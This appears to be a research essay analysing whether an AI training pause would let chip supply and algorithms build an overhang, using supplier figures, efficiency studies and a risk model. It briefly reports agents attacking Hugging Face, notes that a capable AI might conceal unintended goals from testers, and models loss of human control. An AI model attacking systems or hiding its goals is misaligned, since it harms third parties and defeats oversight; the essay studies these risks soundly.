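Nvidia's commitments to buy parts from its suppliers grew by 40%, from $279 billion to $390 billion, in the quarter that ended in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). OpenAI twice paused its frontier training during that quarter. The hardware argument predicts this growth, but this was an easy test because both pauses were short and OpenAI's rivals kept buying. The argument holds only if supply keeps growing when every leading developer stops, possibly for years.

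### How far ahead companies order

A developer that orders tens of thousands of chips waits about half a year for them. A new data centre takes one to two years. Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for new machines. Based on these lead times, which come from Epoch AI, the table shows how many months of a pause would pass without deliveries if every buyer stopped placing orders on the first day but cancelled nothing.

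| What buyers order | Lead time | Three-month pause | One-year pause | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6 months | 0 | 6 | 54 |
| Data centre | 1–2 years | 0 | 0 | 36–48 |
| Very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | 0 | 0 | 24–36 |
| Chip factory upgrade | 2 years | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| New chip factory | 4–5 years | 0 | 0 | 0–12 |

A three-month pause ends before any of the orders it prevented would have been delivered. In a one-year pause, buyers get no new chips in the second half, but data centres and factories still open on schedule. For most of a five-year pause, new factories keep opening, but there are no new chips or data centres.

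A pause can also interrupt deliveries after it ends. If nobody orders a factory for a year, there will be a year without factory openings four or five years later. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* would rather pause chip factories than training runs, because developers can make up lost time in software but not a five-year delay to a large factory.

Nvidia's commitments suggest that chip supply is fixed more than half a year ahead. The company keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so the chips it sold last quarter cost roughly $29 billion to make. At that rate, its $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of production, or about 20 months if sales keep doubling every year. Some of that money is for reserving factory capacity rather than buying parts, and Nvidia may be able to postpone some of it. But because Nvidia has already promised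 to pay for parts, it has a strong reason to keep making chips, even if it has to sell them at a lower price.

In normal times, near-term supply is also very predictable. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centre construction, forecasts how much capacity the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) will build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026. Over six months, that forecast changed by only about 1%. But this was during a boom, when nobody had a reason to cancel.

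Better chip designs arrive less regularly. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, compared with about 32% a year in Belrose's older trend. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A one-year pause could therefore give developers twice as much compute for their money or hardly any more, depending on whether a new generation arrives during it.

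The next generation, Vera Rubin, is already on sale and had a record debut, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Designs still in development would probably reach the market during a pause too. Another commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* expects existing commitments to delay any cuts to hardware research by a few years.

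### How long installed chips stay useful

Chips bought before a pause count towards an overhang only if they are still worth running when it ends. Until recently, most people in the industry expected chips to stay useful for three to five years. But Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that rental prices for four-year-old H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, have begun to rise sharply after years of decline. In November 2025, customers were fully using even Nvidia's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020, according to VectorShift's summary of an Nvidia earnings call.

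These old chips are valuable because compute is scarce, and a pause could make it less scarce. Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) reported that some rental prices were falling in June even though demand for AI was still growing. If developers stopped training and rented out their spare chips, the oldest chips might no longer earn enough to cover their electricity.

Ageing hardly reduces the stock of chips in a short pause because most of them are new. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that rate, two-thirds of the capacity is less than a year old. If every chip lasts five years and nobody buys any more, the stock shrinks by about 1% after one year, 11% after three and a third after four, and is gone after five. If chips last only three years, the stock shrinks by 11% after one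 year and is gone after three.

### Who buys the chips

People debating overhang in 2023 could reasonably treat AI as one of several markets for chips. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts. If AI developers had stopped buying, gamers would still have paid for better chips.

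That is no longer true of Nvidia. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or 93%, from data centres. The rest, including games, brought in $8.2 billion. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, calls demand for AI infrastructure "the central determinant" of Nvidia's financial performance.

Nvidia's operating expenses, which include chip design, were $9.2 billion for the quarter. Its other products contribute only about $6 billion towards those expenses if they earn the same margin as its data centre chips. Without AI customers, Nvidia could not afford its present design effort for long, which weakens the assumption that hardware improves regardless of what AI developers do.

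Manufacturing has a similar problem. Fortune (2025) published a warning that advanced chips are getting more expensive to make while each generation improves less. AI's economic promise justifies the high prices. Without it, the industry would need another reason to keep investing, or advanced chipmaking would become unsustainable.

But at its current margin, Nvidia could lose almost nine-tenths of its sales and still cover its operating expenses, including research. If prices fell, it couldn't absorb as large a loss of sales, but it could probably keep designing chips through a one-year pause, and it would want to if it expected customers to return.

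Other buyers also support some of the hardware AI uses. Phone and computer makers still buy advanced chips, and Second Thoughts gives 2030 as the usual estimate of when AI will take up most of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity. For DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, one analyst it cites expects AI to use more than half of all capacity as early as 2026 and 69% in 2027. A pause would therefore threaten progress in AI processors and memory sooner than progress in the manufacturing methods that all advanced chips share.

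The 93% figure also includes chips that run existing models, and Nvidia doesn't report those sales separately from chips for training. Most of the world's AI compute is either controlled by organizations other than the leading developers or used for something other than frontier training, so a ban on that training would remove only part of the demand for chips. But that part has been growing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 it grew faster than the world's total.

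### What existing models can pay for

If developers had to use all their compute to serve outside customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests, they would keep their income, which is now large. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in July 2026, up from $47 billion a few months earlier. PitchBook (2026) estimates that about 44% of the company's second-quarter revenue remained after the cost of providing its services. At that margin, July's revenue rate would leave roughly $29 billion a year for other expenses, which would not include training during a pause.

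The switch to serving customers would create a temporary surplus of compute. Suppose, as a high estimate, that the leading developers use half of the world's AI compute and spend half of their share on research and training. If they offered all of their research and training compute to customers, the compute available for other uses would rise by a third. With the world's stock tripling every year, new chips add that much in about three months. Demand could therefore absorb the surplus fairly quickly if it kept growing at its usual rate.

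There is already plenty of unmet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Second Thoughts attributes the shortage to agents, since a single request can keep an agent working for hours. But people use agents so much because models became good enough to work unattended. During a pause, new customers could still adopt existing agents, which might sustain growth for a year but seems much less likely to sustain it for five.

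Chip orders may fall even if revenue holds up. Orders depend on how fast the need for compute is growing, except for replacements, which depend on how large it already is. If the need triples in a year, companies must buy twice as much compute as they already have. If it doubles, they must buy as much as they already have, and if it stays the same, they buy only replacements.

If capability depended only on the stock of chips, a one-year pause in which the stock doubled instead of tripling would cause a lasting delay of about four and a half months. If the stock grew by only a third, the delay would be about nine months. A pause can prevent much of the growth in hardware even if AI companies stay profitable.

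Developers also get more out of each chip over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. During a pause, such efficiency gains would let companies serve more customers without buying more chips, but they would also make AI cheaper, which would encourage people to use more of it.

Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) estimates the whole effect. In its central scenario, an international agency strictly limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, and spending on training falls by 90%. Lower compute prices encourage more use of existing models. AI revenue falls by 2% in the first year, when it would otherwise have grown by 63%, and grows by 33% in the second. Chip companies nevertheless lose 56% of their market value immediately, because investors expect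 much less growth.

These results come from assumptions that the author calls "fairly arbitrary", so they are more useful for comparing scenarios than as forecasts. The length of the pause makes little difference. Hyperscalers' shares fall by 33.7% if the pause lasts one year and by 36.7% if it lasts four. The fall depends much more on what proportion of AI's near-term value requires new training runs. It is 26.3% when that proportion is low and 38.9% when it is high.

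### Would investors keep building?

Most spending on AI hardware is a bet on future growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025 and more than double the annualised revenue it reported for that year. PitchBook calculates that to justify its $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at least seven times its $47 billion annualised revenue when it was valued.

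Past spending has also followed advances in capability. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. This is the best available evidence that expected improvements attract money, but it can't show how much investors would have spent on wider use of the same models, because successful products and better models arrived together.

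Investors would also lose some of the information they rely on. Epoch AI expects them to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to look at the returns from each new generation of products before paying for the next. During a pause, they would have no new generation to judge. They could still use sales of existing models to decide whether to build more capacity to serve customers, but those sales would tell them little about the value of a much larger training run.

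Borrowing makes this more dangerous for chipmakers. Nvidia helps finance some of its customers, including with up to $105 billion in credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*. If a pause left OpenAI unable to pay, Nvidia could lose a customer and the money it had guaranteed. The hyperscalers, which accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's sales last quarter, are safer because they have other large businesses. Nvidia's remaining data centre customers, including smaller AI cloud companies, bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

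A fall in share prices alone doesn't necessarily stop chip orders. In June 2026, a sell-off in chip stocks helped push the Nasdaq 100, a mostly technology index, down by 3.3% in a day. Nvidia's revenue still rose by 20% in its next full quarter. But investors had become nervous about prices, and no government had told the largest customers to stop training.

If a pause had an announced end date, companies that believed it would have little reason to stop building data centres. A data centre takes one to two years to build, so one started on the first day of a one-year pause would open around the time the pause ends or later. A company that stopped building would have less capacity than its rivals when the pause ended.

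If a five-year pause had a believable end date, some developers would wait to buy chips, and chipmakers would have reason to build factories early. A developer that wants chips only for training should order them about six months before the end. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the same money will then buy about six times as much compute as on the first day. But if every developer does this, their orders will arrive together, and chipmakers can fill them only if they have already built enough factories. They would need to have any new factory under way within the first year, long before those orders came in.

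Building data centres for future training is much harder to justify when a pause has no end date. Suppose investors think the pause has a one-in-five chance of ending in any given year. A data centre that takes two years to build then has only a 36% chance of opening after the pause ends. Its owners would have to expect enough income from serving customers to make the project worthwhile even if the pause continued.

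### Which pauses stop the growth

During a three-month pause, the chip supply would keep growing almost entirely on schedule. Companies would receive the chips they had already ordered and keep building data centers, whether or not investors panicked. The main exception would be a pause so strict that developers had to switch their chips off. The AI Futures Project thinks an international pause without preparation might require countries to shut down most of their graphics processors for a time. Three months switched off wouldn't damage the chips, but the companies that owned them would lose most of their AI revenue.

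A one-year ban on training would slow the growth somewhat if developers could still sell their existing models. Factories would open and new designs would arrive on time, so the uncertainty is in how many chips customers would want in the second half of the year. Orders might hardly fall if everyone believed in the end date. They could fall sharply within the year if developers had to leave their chips idle and nobody knew when the pause would end, though chips already in production would keep arriving for several months.

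Over five years, chip supply would depend much more on decisions made during the pause than on the earlier trend. With a firm end date and strong income from existing models, manufacturers might keep expanding, though probably more slowly than now. Without those conditions, memory makers could move production back to phones and laptops, whose prices have risen because AI uses so much memory. They could later switch back to AI much faster than they could build a new factory, but replacing lost expertise might take longer. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, already expect a shortage of skilled people to limit how fast manufacturing can expand.

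Governments could also control the supply directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes joint American and Chinese control over new chips, which is relatively easy to establish because only a few companies can design them. The two governments would then decide how much hardware accumulates, even if customers wanted to buy more.

The hardware argument is weakest for an open-ended pause that lasts five years, with most chips idle and few companies buying new ones. By the usual estimates of chip life, nearly all the chips in use when the pause began would be due for replacement by its end, so developers could restart with less compute than they had before.

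## Do ideas keep coming, and can steps be skipped?

If developers keep accumulating chips during a pause, they restart with enough for a training run far larger than any they have done. How close that brings them to their old trend depends on whether algorithms improved during the pause and whether developers can skip the smaller runs that would normally have come first.

### Algorithms that need large runs

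Some new training methods are scale-invariant, meaning they cut the compute needed by the same proportion whatever the size of the run. Others are scale-dependent, saving little in a small run and a great deal in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, describe both with a function f(C), where the new method achieves with C ÷ f(C) operations what the old method achieves with C. The function is constant for scale-invariant methods and rises with C for scale-dependent ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that this difference affects how far capability can rise on a fixed compute budget, but leaves open which kind dominates.

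*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), published in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes an early test by a team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago. The team added known improvements to a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 165 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about a ninth as many as the full model. Three improvements helped even at this size: layer normalization, which keeps signals inside the network in a stable range; rotary embeddings, which encode word order; and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute how words relate to one another. Together they helped about as much as using 3.5 times the compute. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training.

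The team estimated from published results that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gave a gain of 10- to 50-fold or more in large runs. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to methods that need large amounts of compute. But that figure comes largely from reading papers, because the team didn't test the methods at several sizes.

Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with the LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, though only in models of up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They then extended the curves to about 10^22 operations, their estimate of a typical notable training run in 2023. At that size, algorithms had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better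 rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed 3.7, and the scale-invariant improvements contributed 2.6. Counted in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

Anson Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because it covers about five orders of magnitude. He also suspects that better data explains much of the progress, since AI had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and they concede that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

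In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly by combining model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. This is less than the two gains multiplied together, so they partly overlap. The researchers warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb worse data. They think the main achievement of model research was making larger runs possible.

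The two studies agree fairly well on progress in small runs. For runs of about 10^15 operations, Gundlach and colleagues find a total gain of about 76-fold in eleven years, which includes other papers' estimates of the gain from data. That is roughly 1.5-fold a year, well below the threefold a year often assumed for software efficiency.

### Finding a method and profiting from it

A method that helps only in large training runs may still take little compute to invent. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and estimated how much compute was used to develop each one. Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of them. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with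 eight older chips, even though it is the most scale-dependent improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the catalogue omits failed experiments and most later work to check that a method still helps in large models. The compute used to develop new methods was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap would block more of them over time. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would presumably use it more carefully.

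Gundlach and colleagues worry that some valuable methods look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tries them in a large run. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem of ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. After a ban on large runs, developers would therefore have a backlog of promising methods without knowing which ones to use.

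Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few developers do frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. If a ban covers only the largest runs, experiments of that size would remain legal, so this reply supports Davidson's case.

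### Software under three kinds of ban

In the earlier worked example, hardware quadruples and software efficiency triples every year. Suppose small-scale research supplies a factor of 1.5 of that tripling, larger runs supply the remaining factor of 2, and chips keep accumulating during a one-year pause. The lasting delay depends on whether the factor of 2 comes automatically from using known methods in larger runs, or whether researchers must first do new work at that size.

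| What stops for a year | Lasting delay if known methods improve with scale | Lasting delay if researchers need new work at large scale |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | None | 3.3 months |
| Large runs and all research on algorithms | 2.0 months | 5.3 months |

Scale-dependent progress therefore makes a ban on large runs more effective while the ban lasts, but it can also help developers catch up afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers use one fixed design in ever larger runs. The design's measured efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, although nobody invents anything, and doesn't rise at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. If a ban held compute constant for a year, developers would miss the 63% gain, but they would get it as soon as they trained with a year's worth of extra compute.

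The right-hand column may overstate the delay in the long run, because developers would return to research with more compute for experiments. Experiments could continue even during a ban on large training runs. If final training runs take a tenth of a company's research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, stopping them would free enough compute to expand experiments by about 11%.

A ban on all frontier research would stop more of this work, but only if governments could enforce it. Companies would still want to make their existing models cheaper to run, and some of those improvements would help with training later. Universities could continue small experiments unless the ban covered them too.

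A ban's effect also depends on how it defines a training run. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from post-training (further training after pretraining), especially reinforcement learning. A rule that limited only pretraining would not have affected that progress.

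Different estimates of software progress imply very different results over a long ban. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, the largest permitted run would become about eight times as efficient in five years. Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, the same run would become 100,000 times as efficient in five years, though some of that growth probably depends on larger runs and wouldn't continue under a cap.

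AI systems trained before the ban could do some of the research. Developers could improve them only through smaller training runs and post-training, so they would act more like extra staff whose numbers grow with the supply of chips.

Those numbers are already growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They also cite a comparison of human and AI research decisions, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

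More AI researchers would help most with work they can test using little compute. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, suggests that many past improvements in training data are of this kind, because a researcher can filter the data, train a small model and measure the result. Other gains are more limited. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can at most double its speed. If two stages of training use equal compute, eliminating nearly all of the compute for one only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how far researchers can replace experiment compute was inconclusive. So existing AI systems would probably raise the 1.5-fold rate, but it is unclear by how much.

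### Going straight to a much larger run

Along with the question about a GPT-4-sized run in 2018, Stein-Perlman asks in the AI Impacts post how much weaker a model trained with 10^28 operations would be if a developer did the run now instead of in a few years. Barnett's figures imply that frontier runs in 2025 used roughly 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so this run would be 100 to 1,000 times larger.

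An early run could be weaker because its methods are older, or because its developers lack practice with runs of nearly that size. If research continued during a pause, only the lack of practice would hold developers back afterwards. If research stopped too, their methods would also be out of date.

How much a developer loses by using old methods depends on how fast software improves. Suppose a developer does the run three years early. If software efficiency triples each year, the result is as good as a run of about 4 × 10^26 operations with the later methods. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the equivalent is 10^25 operations, and if it grows 1.5-fold, 3 × 10^27. If much of the apparent progress comes from using known methods in larger runs, the lowest rate is the most relevant, and an early run loses relatively little.

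Nobody has done this experiment, but Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models comes close. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. The comparison suggests that software became two to five times as efficient each year, or about 30 to 3,000 times as efficient over five years. This may exaggerate the penalty at the frontier, because a small model can learn from the output of a larger one (distillation), and estimates of training compute usually leave out the larger model. A developer attempting the first run of 10^28 operations has no larger model to learn from, whenever it does the run.

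The rule for dividing compute between model size and data gives some idea of how much compute a developer can waste through lack of practice. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published one such rule in 2020, based on experiments with fairly small models. It was close to the best rule for the runs they tested but put too little data into larger ones. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" rule. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. A developer who had jumped from Kaplan's scale to that of 2023, still using the 2020 rule, would have wasted nearly three-quarters of the run's compute.

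That is a serious loss, but it is less than one year's growth in training compute if compute grows fourfold a year. Skipping steps could therefore be worthwhile if a large stock of chips had built up during a pause. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which rule many developers used.

### What has to happen in order

Training itself takes months. Meta used about 30.8 million chip-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, equivalent to 80 days on 16,000 chips. Ten times as many chips could in principle finish the same job in eight days. But developers want the extra chips for a larger model, and a run that needs ten times the computation still takes 80 days on ten times the chips, or longer if the chips spend more time waiting for one another.

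Engineers also have to keep a larger training run stable. Patel and Han describe what tends to break as models and clusters grow: the corrections that adjust the model during training become enormous or vanish, memory runs out, and data moves too slowly between chips. Money doesn't solve these problems immediately. According to SemiAnalysis, even OpenAI had problems with pretraining during the 18 months when its gains came from post-training, although it later fixed them.

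Developers could practise some of this during a ban. Nine of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue used a negligible number of operations, because they do the same calculations more efficiently and engineers need only a few training steps to test them. Some of these tests briefly need a large cluster, so engineers could run them under a ban that counted total operations but not under a limit on the number of connected chips.

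Developers can also keep collecting data and writing training tasks during a ban on training, which would give them extra time to build up a supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress without stopping it, although a common worry is that AI needs records of millions of attempts at every kind of job, which could take years or decades to gather.

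Developers couldn't do all of the post-training work in advance, however. Epoch AI notes that training models to reason would plausibly have been wasted effort on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important for much larger models. If the next jump in size makes other techniques worthwhile, developers will have to discover them after the new base model exists, which adds time that more pretraining chips can't save.

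A ban on large training runs alone would leave most research teams in place. After a ban on all research, companies would have to rehire people and relearn whatever their former staff had never written down. The leading companies have recently at least doubled their staff every year, so they are evidently good at absorbing newcomers. But those newcomers joined colleagues who were already training models, and few such colleagues might remain after a long pause.

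None of these steps obviously takes years when chips are available, and some can overlap. If a ban on large runs still allowed research, data collection and brief engineering tests, developers would probably need months to return to a competitive scale after it ended. A thorough research ban would add the time needed to rebuild teams, which nobody has measured for AI.

### What followers can show

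Late entrants may appear to skip steps when they are using methods that others developed. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and on weaker chips. Josephson credits much of V3's strong performance to better algorithms, but DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 methods that Barnett catalogued for the model. The other 12 came from elsewhere, and the true share of outside methods may be higher because developers tend to cite their own work.

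Followers have since stayed close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long an open-weight model took to reach a score the frontier had reached earlier. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

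Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's own index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Followers may therefore match the leaders' test scores before they match the leaders' abilities.

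It is hard to tell how much followers learn directly from the leaders' models. Chinese developers released no flagship models for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and critics took this as proof that they had depended on distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that the arrival of K3.1 Pro despite those defences is evidence against the critics' claim. Moonshot attributes the gains of its previous model, K3, to original changes in architecture. Even if Moonshot is right, a follower can still learn from published papers, from former employees and from knowing that something works.

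Gan's model of a leader and a follower tries to separate copying from original work:

speed of the follower = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. The constant δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6% in the main scenario. A follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion.

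Gan calls the 81% "model implied, not directly measured". It follows mainly from the AI Futures Project's judgments that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. If a follower that normally stays six months behind would need twelve months to close the gap, much of its speed must have come from the leader. The result is sensitive to the size of the lead. With the catch-up time held at twelve months, a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds gives a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for six months and 58% for eight.

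In the same simple version, if the leader has a six-month lead and the diffusion share is 80%, a follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the follower's usual speed. Without anyone to copy, the follower would need about 29 months to cover the gap that takes twelve with diffusion. A leading developer after a pause would have more compute and better researchers than this follower, so 29 months isn't a forecast for that developer. But it would have to find for itself the ideas that a follower normally gets from the leader.

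The three-month gap therefore overstates how fast developers could catch up after a general pause. Moonshot is three months behind companies that kept training larger models and showed what was possible. If every company stops, nobody makes the missing year of discoveries for others to copy. Followers could still approach the level of the leaders' last models during or after the pause, but this would only bring them to where the frontier stopped.

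The evidence applies much better to a company that pauses alone. Its competitors keep making progress, and it can learn from them when it resumes work, as Moonshot does now. The same would be true after an international pause if one country stayed outside it, or if a secret project kept working and its methods leaked.

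## What a fast restart costs and how a pause can be designed to avoid it

### Steady progress, or a halt and then a jump

If governments halted training and research for two years, and developers made up all the lost progress on the day the halt ended, safety researchers would have had two years with the old models and no time with the generations in between. Steady progress would have given them a few months with each generation.

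Institutions need calendar time, regardless of how fast AI advances. Legislators take months or years to write a law, and agencies need time to hire and train inspectors, so a halt lets both catch up with existing technology. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project points out that people limit how fast society changes, even if AI systems think a hundred times faster. But governments lose experience with the intermediate systems, including their accidents. For example, OpenAI paused in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and weaker agents might never have revealed the problem.

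The AI Futures Project argues that time late in the takeoff period is worth much more to researchers than time early in it, because going too fast is more dangerous by then and the stronger AI systems can help with the safety work. Kokotajlo also doubts that this work can be done in a few months. A capable AI with goals its developers didn't intend might conceal them, so researchers can't rely on testing it and fixing what they find. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps redo training runs with a different design.

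Gan tests how much the timing of a pause matters. The model uses the AI Futures Project's 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during an 18-month takeoff at full speed. In the pause, developers stop capability research for 12 months, move the freed compute to safety research, and then resume their old path at its old speed. If they pause at the very beginning of the takeoff, the probability of losing control falls to 15%, and no later start lowers it more.

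That remains true if the strongest models make safety research three times as productive as the earliest ones do. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn from early models also stops being useful by the end. In that case, the best time to stop is month 9.2, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for stopping at once.

In Gan's scenario, waiting gains only three percentage points, but the scenario's threefold increase in productivity may be too low. Kokotajlo imagines a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as able as a human and a hundred times as fast. If developers had anything like that late in the takeoff period, an extra month then would be worth far more than in Gan's scenario.

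### Risk per month and risk per step

These results assume that progress resumes at its old speed. To analyze a faster restart, Gan separates two kinds of risk, following Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it adds up month by month. Step risk comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes.

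Gan measures both as a hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe happens now if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, h is state risk, k is step risk, and speed is the rate at which F rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to it halves the hazard. If nobody learns anything about safety, S stays at zero, and the total over the takeoff period is

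H = ∫ h(F) × (months spent per unit of capability) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386. Speed affects only the first term of H, because a faster developer spends fewer months at each dangerous level but takes the same steps.

Suppose that safety research achieves nothing and developers pause for 12 months at the start. A year at the first model's hazard of 0.00235 a month adds only 0.028 to H, while faster progress through the later levels subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

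This reverses the usual worry about overhang. Nobody has learned anything during the pause, so the fast catch-up is its only benefit. The result depends on later models being much more dangerous than the first. If every level carried the same monthly risk, any pause would increase the total risk by making the whole period longer.

The benefit also shrinks the later the pause starts, because the model developers keep during it is more dangerous. By month 12.8, the break-even point mentioned earlier, the monthly risk from keeping the current model is nine to ten times what it was at the start.

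The usual worry applies again if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, a possibility Gan credits to Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the formula above, doubling the speed doubles a step's monthly risk but halves the number of months it takes, so the step's total risk stays the same. If the monthly risk instead rose with the square of speed, every step would be twice as dangerous at twice the speed. With that change to Gan's scenario, and full-speed risk still at 75%, the same early pause would raise the probability by about 2.7 percentage points. The pause stops being beneficial once the exponent on speed passes about 1.6. Nobody has measured this exponent, but it could well be above 1, because some safety tests take a fixed time and a faster developer must skip some of them or finish them late.

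A fast restart also looks worse if safety research works. The table gives the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario for a 12-month pause at or near the start.

| Safety research | No pause | Pause, then a fast restart | Pause, then the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves nothing | 75% | 70% | 76% |
| Works as well as Gan assumes | 75% | 20% | 15% |

In the bottom row, developers use the freed compute for safety research during the pause, and most of the fall in risk comes from what they learn then. A fast restart gives up part of this gain because researchers have over six months less to keep learning before the most capable models arrive. The size of this loss depends on how well researchers would have used those months.

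### Restarting at the old speed

Developers with more compute don't have to spend it all on faster progress. Gan shows this with what the paper calls the replay identity:

x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Here x₀ is the share of compute a developer spent on capability research before the pause, τ is the length of the pause, K is total compute, which grows at rate G, and u is the time since the start of the old development path. The right side is the research compute the developer would have used at that stage without a pause. The left side shows that the developer can use the same amount after a pause by reducing the share.

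In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year and capability research normally uses half of it. After a one-year pause, research needs only one eighth of the compute to match its pre-pause level, because an eighth of four times the compute is half of the original amount. If a rule limits research to that share, the restart speed is 1 and every later milestone arrives exactly a year late, even though the supply of chips never stopped growing. Such a rule can therefore produce the full delay of the cumulative-inputs model even when all the conditions for catch-up are present.

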